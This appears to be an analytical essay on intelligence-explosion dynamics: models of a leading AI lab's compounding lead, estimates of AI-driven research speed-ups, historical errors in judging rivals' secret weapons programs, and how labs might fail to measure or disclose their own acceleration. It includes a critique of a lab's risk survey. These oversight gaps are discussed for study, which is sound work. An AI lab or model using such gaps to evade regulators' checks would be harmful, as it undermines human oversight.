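Each month the leader makes *a* months of progress and the follower makes one, which adds *a* − 1 months to the lead, *L*. Theft, imitation, rediscovery and departing staff close a fraction *d* of the lead each month, or *d* × *L*. A bigger lead gives rivals more to copy, so the monthly loss grows with the lead. If *a* is constant, the lead settles where gain and loss are equal, at (*a* − 1)/*d* months. For example, if the leader works twice as fast as its rivals and they close a tenth of the gap each month, the lead settles at ten months.

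Better secrecy raises that ceiling, but the benefit arrives slowly. Halving d to 0.05 doubles the final lead to 20 months, but a lab that starts four months ahead would be 11.2 months ahead after a year instead of 8.2.

Now suppose that the lead itself makes the leader faster, so that a = 1 + k × L, where k is the extra speed that each month of lead provides. The equation becomes:

dL/dt = (k − d) × L

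The lead grows without limit only if k is greater than d. If k is smaller, the lead shrinks towards zero, even though the leader always works faster than the follower.

| Leader's acceleration factor, with d = 0.1 | Lead after one year, starting from four months | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no acceleration) | 1.2 months | none |
| 2 | 8.2 months | 10 months |
| 1 + 0.05 × L | 2.2 months | none |
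| 1 + 0.1 × L | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 + 0.2 × L | 13.3 months | no limit |

The atomic bomb resembles the first row, since the leader had no acceleration and the follower had plenty to copy. The last row is what people fear from AI: the leader starts out working 1.8 times as fast as the follower, and a year later works about 3.7 times as fast.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is that the follower may accelerate too. If the leader works at twice the old pace and the follower at one and a half times, the leader gains only half a month on the follower each month, and the lead settles at five months instead of ten.

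If two labs speed up in exactly the same way, three months apart, and nothing leaks between them, the follower reaches each level of capability three months after the leader, however fast they go. But at an acceleration factor of 2, those three months contain six months of ordinary progress, and at a factor of 10 they contain thirty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that self-improving AI would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all. Anyone who measured the lead by release dates, as estimates of a four-month open-weight lag do, would miss this widening because the time between releases would stay the same.

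In the model, every lead also shrinks to zero when a is 1, yet closed models stayed months ahead of open-weight ones through 2024 and early 2025, when AI did little of the research. The closed labs had more chips and more money, so in practice a has to include every reason the leader works faster than the follower, not just its use of AI.

The value of d isn't really constant either. It should fall if a lab stops releasing its best models or replaces its methods before rivals can copy them, and rise if the lab's researchers start leaving. The follower also does not have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, and it can start with the easier ideas that the leader has already used up.

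### Returns to research effort

Economists have estimated something close to k. Once AI does all the research, each software improvement gives the lab a larger or more capable AI workforce, which speeds up the search for the next improvement, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect is stronger.

Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as:

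dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much more progress extra labour brings, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI supplies all the labour, E grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A varies as A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

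In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. At their average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume, based on recent progress, that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and by the end research would be moving more than ten times as fast as it does now.

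The uncertainty is large enough to reverse this result. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two include values below 1. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before, and the same nine doublings would take more than six years.

The estimates may also be too high, because computing grew rapidly in the years they cover and some of the progress credited to researchers probably depended on bigger machines. Other problems could have the opposite effect. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and the calculation treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, even though a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

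Taken at face value, the central estimates allow a rough check on whether a lead would grow. Software quality doubles with every 4.5 months of ordinary progress, so if two fully automated labs are 4.5 months apart, the leader works 31% faster than the follower. While the follower works at the normal pace, the leader gains 0.31 months of progress each month. With d at 0.1, it loses 0.45 months to diffusion over the same time, so its lead shrinks. Once the follower's own pace has doubled, the same 31% is worth 0.62 months each month, and the lead would grow unless AI also helped rivals copy faster.

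No lab is fully automated yet. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better software helps before that point: a lab can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and AI can take over tasks that only people could do. Taking over tasks can speed up a lab even if r is below 1, but the gain ends when no tasks are left. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that is right, the value of r will start to matter soon.

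### Ten times faster researchers

The evidence from 2026 concerns partly automated labs. Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers about ten times faster. AI also has to provide more help every month to keep that pace from falling, because the lab uses up its easy ideas sooner while its human workforce grows at about the old rate.

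Tenfold here refers to speed, not headcount. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate each other's work. Cotra is surprised by how closely the figure matches the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's informal staff polls, but such loose evidence adds little.

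Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, reaches a lower figure. It assumes that the pace of algorithmic research varies as labour speed to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45, and that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress. With computing for experiments held fixed:

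overall pace = 2/3 × (labour speed)^0.55 + 1/3

For the overall pace to double, algorithmic research must go 2.5 times as fast, which requires researchers to work about 5.3 times as fast. The formula ignores diminishing returns, which explains part of the difference from Cotra's figure. The result is also very sensitive to the exponent on labour. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.3, researchers would have to work 21 times as fast, and at 0.7, 3.7 times as fast.

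| Estimate | Speed-up of labour needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research, main estimate | about 5.3 |
| Redwood Research's formula with other exponents | 3.7 to 21 |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood Research | about 8 |
| Cotra, after several months of faster progress | about 10 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's statement that doubling its pace would take roughly ten times the gain in productivity it was seeing. Its staff put that gain at fourfold. Redwood Research was very sceptical of both claims. In April it guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which by its formula would speed up overall progress by only 18%. Seven months later METR put the overall speed-up at about twofold. Either Anthropic's AI improved a great deal in between, or the April guess was too low, or both.

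Cotra then argues that faster researchers will produce better AI, which will make them faster still, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is the most disputable step. An outsider would see the same year at a doubled pace whether the acceleration factor was on its way to 4 or levelling off at 2. In the simple model above, the lead keeps growing in the first case but stops growing once it reaches ten months in the second. Levelling off is possible because, by Cotra's own account of diminishing returns, AI's contribution has to grow just to hold the pace steady.

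*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that writing code faster does not make experiments finish sooner. Teams still need computing time, electricity and clean data to find out whether an idea works, so hardware and checking become the bottlenecks. Cotra's calculation partly answers this objection by giving experiments as much weight as labour. But it assumes that extra labour keeps yielding progress at the same proportional rate, however far labour gets ahead of computing.

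### Whether computing stops the loop

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests that assumption. If a researcher can replace a hundred experiments with one well-chosen experiment, labour can substitute for computing power. If every idea needs a big test, whoever thought of it, the two are complements, and extra labour soon becomes useless without extra computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes, below 1 for complements, and exactly 1 in the kind of formula that Cotra and Redwood Research use.

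The elasticity has little effect on research output while labour is only slightly ahead of computing, but a very large effect once labour is far ahead. The table below shows how much research output increases when labour grows and computing stays fixed, assuming the two start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
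| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 330 |

A thousandfold increase is plausible. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. Once AI works at expert level for about the same running cost, these figures imply that the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for error.

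Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If a company responds by using far more computing per employee, it can evidently substitute one for the other easily. Their estimate was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion without more chips as long as ideas did not become too hard to find.

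The second model counts the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its best AI models. Those models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is near zero, a million AI researchers would add almost nothing without more computing to test their ideas.

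The data are too thin to choose between the models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a lab can run, which the second model is supposed to track, and Whitfill and Wu admit that it could make the second result badly wrong. The first result is also fragile. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 under which the inputs are complements.

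METR's estimate provides a little more evidence. By Redwood Research's formula, doubling overall progress requires algorithmic research to go 2.5 times as fast. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double the speed of that research on a fixed stock of chips. So if AI did cause Anthropic's progress to double, either labour and computing are weaker complements than this assumes, or the company also gave its researchers much more computing for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but there are no public figures for the computing used in experiments.

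Computing for experiments is one possible bottleneck for a lab. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the computing that runs the AI researchers, the computing that trains the next model, data, and human labour. A shortage of any of these could weaken the link from better AI to faster research.

Whether chips are the bottleneck also affects how well a lead would survive copying. If they are, the lab with the most chips stays ahead, but its lead compounds slowly and satellites can photograph the data centers that hold the chips. If they are not, the lead can compound quickly, but it consists of software and methods, which a rival could steal and, with enough chips of its own, use. The conditions that raise k therefore tend to raise d as well. A hidden lead would be safest where software matters a lot and the rival has too few chips to use what it steals.

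### How long each round takes

Even with enough chips, an AI cannot help build its successor until its own training is finished. Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one cycle of this process takes. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more.

Models of an intelligence explosion often treat the feedback as continuous, and in some, capability becomes infinite by a particular date. Ord proves that this cannot happen if the generation time has a minimum, however much each generation improves on the last, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. In computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers double the speed of their own computers in two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. They complete infinitely many doublings within four years only because the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord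 thinks real generation times are very unlikely to approach zero.

A fixed generation time slows the growth of a compounding lead but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example, a four-month lead grew at a net 10% a month and reached 13.3 months after a year. If the gains arrive only once a quarter, at 30% each time, the lead reaches 11.4 months. If they arrive once a year, it reaches 8.8 months.

Ord suggests a plausible course for an AI-driven speed-up. Progress begins at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI shortens the rounds. When the rounds can't get any shorter, it settles at a fast but steady rate, then slows as AI approaches some limit, such as the best its hardware or training data allow. If progress follows this course, the lead in the simple model compounds only during the speed-up. At a steady factor of 10, with d at 0.1, the lead over a follower still working at the old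 pace would approach 90 months. It would erode as older leads did once the leader neared its limit and slowed down, but a temporary lead of that size might be all the leader needed.

An outsider who watched the speed-up begin could not tell how it would end. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether growth will explode, since a slow stretch can come before a fast one, or a fast one before a slow one. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be alarming, but it is compatible with a curve that never becomes vertical. Results near the borderline are also extremely sensitive to small changes in the parameters. In the simple model with d at 0.1, a four-month lead grows to 5.1 months after a year if k is 0.12, and shrinks to 3.1 months if k is 0.08. Benchmarks could hardly distinguish the two cases, yet after five years the leads would be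 13.3 months and 1.2 months.

Whether progress looks steady or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same record shows exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. An acceleration factor taken from the slope of a capability index depends on the scale in the same way, but the number of months a follower takes to reach the leader's old level does not, because people who use different scales can still agree on when the follower reached it.

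Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. This would usefully supplement benchmark scores, because a lab whose generations are getting shorter has more room to compound its gains than one making larger improvements at constant intervals.

### What a lead is worth outside the lab

A lab could be years ahead in AI research and still change the outside world rather slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than how quickly AI improves. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but testing them in patients takes years. Kapoor et al. see this as a reason to reform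 drug testing, since institutions can change and some of the delay may be unnecessary.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that success on easily checked tasks shows how close AI is to automating research. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable result, in which an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops have somewhat lower standards, so the two results are compatible. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve, which matters because k depends on how much of the research AI can do without people.

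The atomic monopoly partly supports their main argument. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet it could not use that advantage to control events in Prague. But it had few bombs and strong reasons not to use them. A lab can run millions of copies of its AI and use them for many kinds of work short of war, so reluctance to use the technology may restrain a lab less.

Institutions also slow some fields more than others. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. An attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software doesn't need a regulator's approval or a new factory to exploit it, while the defenders have to get thousands of organisations to install a fix. A state could start using a ten-month lead in finding software flaws in the first week, whereas clinical trials could take up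 the whole of a similar lead in drug discovery.

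## Errors in estimating a rival's hidden progress

Governments and companies usually have to respond to a rival's lead before they can measure it, so they act on estimates. Researchers can now use declassified documents and official inquiries to check governments' past estimates of several secret weapons programs. Some estimates were far too high and others far too low, and governments made both mistakes about Iraq, eleven years apart.

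| Program | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Two Los Alamos physicists, August 1943: Germany might have many bombs by the end of the year | Germany never built a bomb or a working reactor |
| Soviet atomic bomb | US intelligence, July 1949: mid-1950 at the earliest, most likely mid-1953 | First test on 29 August 1949 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | US intelligence, 1958: the Soviet Union could have 100 by about 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962 | Four in service in 1961 |
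| Iraqi nuclear program | US target list, January 1991: two nuclear sites | More than twenty |
| Iraqi weapons | US intelligence, October 2002: Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear program | No stockpiles, and no nuclear program since 1991 |

Some of these estimators were more careful than others. The physicists, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, described a possibility, and the 1958 figures were for what the Soviet Union could build if it tried. The 2002 analysts stated as fact that Iraq had the weapons. The 1949 analysts' early date was wrong by only about ten months, but their most likely date was off by nearly four years. A CIA memorandum repeated both dates on 20 September 1949, when the Air Force was already studying fallout from the Soviet test.

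### Picturing the rival as oneself

German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had uranium, heavy water and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. The Americans knew that a bomb was probably feasible and assumed that the Germans had reached the same conclusion and acted on it. But the German army decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the project stayed small.

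The Germans made the same mistake in reverse. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. According to transcripts released in 1992, Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. The Germans had not come close to a bomb, so they assumed that nobody else had. Judging a rival's progress by one's own can therefore lead one to overestimate a rival who is behind or underestimate one who is ahead.

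American estimates of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb were wrong partly because they misjudged its uranium supply. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years because it lacked high-grade ore and the industry to process it. But the Soviets mined poor ore on a vast scale, much of it in occupied Germany, and had stolen the American bomb design. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had told the secretary of war in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. Their estimate was much closer, although they had no special information about the Soviet project.

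Before 1991, American analysts watched for Iraqi purchases of centrifuge parts because they assumed a modern country would enrich uranium with centrifuges. Iraq was working on centrifuges but had put more effort into calutrons, which separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones by sending a beam of charged atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so they land in a different place. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks rushing Iraqi calutrons away from a military base. The Air Force's own survey of the war lists more than twenty sites, of which only two had been known.

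### What it means to find nothing

The missile gap was a belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The first Soviet model was too heavy to move except by rail, so analysts searched photographs of the railways for launch sites. They found almost none, but U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the missiles could have been in the rest.

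How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose an analyst gives even odds that a large missile force exists. If the search had only a 10% chance of finding a piece of it, finding nothing should lower the probability from 50% to 47%. If it had an 80% chance, the probability should fall to 17%. Before American satellites began returning pictures in August 1960, the search for Soviet missiles was weak, so finding none was little evidence against a large force. The satellites gradually made the search much more likely to succeed. The official estimate was 50 to 100 launchers in June 1961 and 10 to 25 in September. Even the September estimate was too high, because the Soviet Union had decided to build very few of its clumsy first missile and wait for a better one. The United States had about forty in service.

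The search in 2002 was much better, but analysts gave it little weight. The presidential commission that reported in 2005, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" on almost everything about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq was unarmed and took the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful deception. Under this reasoning, finding weapons and finding none both supported the conclusion that Iraq was armed. Iraq contributed to the error by destroying its chemical weapons in secret in 1991 without keeping proper records, and Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have some.

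### The price of being wrong

An analyst who misses a threat usually suffers more than one who exaggerates it. Treating a miss as the worse error can be reasonable for the people preparing against the threat. If being caught unprepared does ten times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily, it makes sense to prepare whenever the threat's probability is above about 9%. But a 9% probability is still low, and an analyst who reports such a threat as likely has confused whether to prepare for it with whether it is likely.

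Institutions can also have more direct interests. During the missile gap, Air Force intelligence consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and the Air Force would build and operate the American missiles needed in response. Analysts for the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates. These were closer to the truth, but the Army and Navy's incentives were no better, so a low estimate from an interested party deserves as much suspicion as a high one.

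In 1991, analysts learned that they had missed an entire enrichment program in Iraq, and their determination not to repeat that mistake explains much of their overestimate of Iraqi weapons programs in 2002. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence detected an "over-reaction to previous errors" and warned that worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become the accepted view. After the missile gap, when American analysts had overestimated Soviet missile numbers, they overcorrected in the opposite direction. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that official American forecasts of those numbers in the 1960s had mostly been too low.

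An estimator who has just been badly wrong has a reason to change methods, but not to skew the next estimate in the opposite direction. American intelligence's failure to spot Iraq's calutrons in 1991 was evidence that it could overlook things there, but not evidence of what Iraq had in 2002, after years of war damage, sanctions and inspection.

### How a false race becomes a real one

A mistaken belief about a rival can become true when a country acts on it. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each and take turns building enough to match the other's arsenal, which each overestimates by 30%. The first builds up to 130. The second mistakes this for 169 and builds up to that number. After six such turns, one side has about 480, although neither wanted more than equality.

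The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though the September 1961 intelligence estimate had removed the original reason for alarm, a supposed missile gap. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, admitted that the country would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also thought the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one.

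Fear of a German bomb similarly persuaded scientists who disliked the idea of an atomic bomb to help build one. In January 1944 British intelligence told the Americans that Germany was doing no large-scale work, but Groves wanted certainty. American investigators did not capture convincing papers until that November, in Strasbourg, and by then the project had enough momentum to continue without the German threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The Soviet biological weapons program also grew partly because Soviet leaders wrongly doubted that the United States had abandoned such weapons after President Nixon renounced them in 1969.

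A lab that suspects a rival of a hidden threefold speed-up may respond by shortening its safety tests and handing more of its research to AI agents, so the rival then faces a real speed-up. When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, critics objected that it had offered little evidence of a Chinese project to race against. Such a suspicion would also be harder to dispel than the missile gap, because satellites could photograph missile launchers but can't show how much AI is speeding up a lab's research.

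### Misjudging AI labs and countries

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, underrated Chinese researchers when he put the United States two or three years ahead of China in AI. The following January DeepSeek released R1, only four months after OpenAI released o1. Investors then made the opposite error, underestimating how much computing Chinese researchers needed. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, partly because of reports that DeepSeek had trained a frontier model for under $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model, V3, and DeepSeek had stated in its paper that the figure excluded the cost of previous research and experiments.

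Later that year, outsiders underrated an American lab because they judged it by its released product. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many reviewers found it disappointing and some concluded that progress was levelling off. But OpenAI had announced in July that a different, unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Claude Mythos Preview led to both underestimates and overestimates of AI progress in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* admits a complete failure to anticipate it. The paper also calculates, without treating the scenario as likely, that if the length of task AI can handle doubled every month, then by the end of 2026 AI systems would be completing tasks that take a person about five years. Anthropic's own analysis of the jump found that progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the faster trend began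 with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. METR's estimate that autumn, which drew on several more models, was close to the lower figure. The higher one had rested on a two-month interval between two models.

In 2026, informed people more often guessed too low. Greenblatt, for example, expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that METR's estimate puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025 and that many readers at the time thought far too fast. METR's estimate persuaded many people to expect powerful AI sooner. The lesson of Iraq is that, after guessing too low so often, forecasters may now be inclined to guess too high.

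Caveats also disappear as quickly as Butler feared. METR's conclusion covered well-specified tasks, and its team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3. The one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits both points and states only that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

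### Developers who felt faster

The people running a bomb project had a much better idea of their own progress. On 30 December 1944 Groves reported that the first uranium bomb should be ready about 1 August 1945, and it was. He could compare the enriched uranium his plants were producing with the amount the bomb needed. He was less sure of the plutonium bomb, but he knew what problems its design had run into. An outsider who stole Groves's schedule would have learned how far along the project really was. AI developers have no equivalent material to weigh, and they can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

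In a 2025 randomised trial, METR found that programmers misjudged how AI affected their own speed. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it. Outside experts in economics had predicted a time saving of 39%, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

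The result belongs to the tools of early 2025, and METR began a second trial that August with newer ones. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Group | Change in time taken when using AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

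Both later intervals include zero, but METR does not conclude that AI made little difference. It considers the second trial an unreliable guide, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

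If AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 90% on the other half, the average saving is 50%, but a trial in which the developer submits only the first half will measure 10%. Such a trial misses more of the benefit as the tools improve. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

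### Faster at what?

Asking people instead brings back the problem that the first trial exposed, and adds another, because "four times as productive" has several meanings, which Redwood Research distinguishes. A company might value its AI as much as having staff who worked four times as fast, or only as much as having four times as many staff, which would be worth much less. The phrase may also mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which can be true even if much of that work was hardly worth doing.

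METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

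Anthropic's March 2026 poll, the source of its fourfold figure, was rougher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes it as an informal, voluntary Slack poll of staff, with fixed options and an example of a 1.25-fold gain that may have influenced their answers. Anthropic warned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions. Redwood Research suspected that well-informed employees would put the gain closer to 1.5-fold.

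Estimates based on work records don't rely on memory, but they still leave open how much the extra output was worth. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 to estimate that the tasks they did with coding agents would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without the agents. It treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI used language models to assess the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It estimated that on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than an experienced engineer could have done unaided in 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also treats its estimates as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

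Even a full count of a company's code doesn't establish how much AI has increased its researchers' output. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under the simplest model, their total output grows with the square root of the amount of code they write, so Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies a 2.8-fold rise in output. But in METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines when they used AI, and Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many for the same work. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in useful code. With that figure, a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code puts the rise in output between 1.84-fold and 2.08-fold. Kwa still thinks the true figure is probably above 2, and says Anthropic's internal data could settle part of the question.

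### Sixteen answers

In May 2026 METR published a criticism of a survey that Anthropic had used to make a formal judgement about risk. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for its models, so its February risk report relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

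METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a survey of 16 employees in which the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Their answers would have been the same whether they all thought the chance was 45% or 1%. The review recommends adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also objects that the introduction presented the survey as a way to rule out a higher risk level, and that one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

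Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them was the person whose missing answer Anthropic counted as a no. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, their errors would have gone uncorrected. Correcting errors in only one direction shifts the total, even if every correction is right.

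METR's most important objection, which does not depend on the survey's wording, is that AI could speed up research dramatically without being able to replace a junior researcher in every respect. For example, it could run all the experiments while people chose the direction. Even an accurate answer to Anthropic's question would therefore not have revealed the acceleration factor. METR was reassured about Opus 4.6 chiefly because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. That kind of reassurance is not available for a model that stays inside the lab.

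### Hiding what nobody has measured

A lab may therefore conceal its acceleration without meaning to. If it has never measured the speed-up, it has no figure to publish and its employees have none to leak. Inspectors who read every internal document would find only opinions about how large the speed-up was. Even METR, which had deep access to Anthropic in autumn 2026, could not reach one agreed interpretation of the evidence there. A government surprised by such a lab might look for a cover-up and find that the lab's own staff were surprised too.

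A lab can take a long time to notice its own acceleration. METR dates the faster trend in Anthropic's scores from October 2025, but Anthropic did not warn investors until November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. AI's share of the speed-up was smaller at first, so the company did not necessarily miss a whole year of AI-driven acceleration. But Anthropic measures itself more openly than most labs, and a lab that had set no threshold might have noticed even later.

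If a company takes on new duties once it finds that its AI progress has doubled in speed, it has some reason to ask only coarse questions about that speed, or none at all. Outsiders would struggle to tell this deliberate ignorance from ordinary carelessness, because the company's statement that it does not know would be true in both cases.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When developers refuse to work without AI, researchers can still measure how much a newer model speeds up their work compared with an older one. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 during eight hours of work on making a training script run faster. Participants with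 Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This pilot used one easily graded task and measured the ratio between two models, not the gain over working unaided. It also did not test whether the participants would choose good research questions. But a lab could repeat the exercise with each new internal model, including those it never releases. With twenty employees working eight hours each, this would take 160 hours of staff time, and a regulator could ask for the dated results, which would be more definite than the staff's impressions.

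## What secrecy costs those who keep it

A lab that hides its progress may also slow that progress. Outsiders can't improve on work they have never seen, and people on the same side may duplicate it. Mistakes last longer when few people can notice them. Those who did the work get no public credit, which can make recruiting harder. If these drawbacks are large enough, a lab may give up secrecy even though nobody has caught it.

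### Inventions ordered into secrecy

American patents provide the best measurements of how much follow-on invention is lost to secrecy. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. Applicants could not get a patent while the order lasted, could not appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one application in 25, and lifted nearly all that remained on 30 November 1945.

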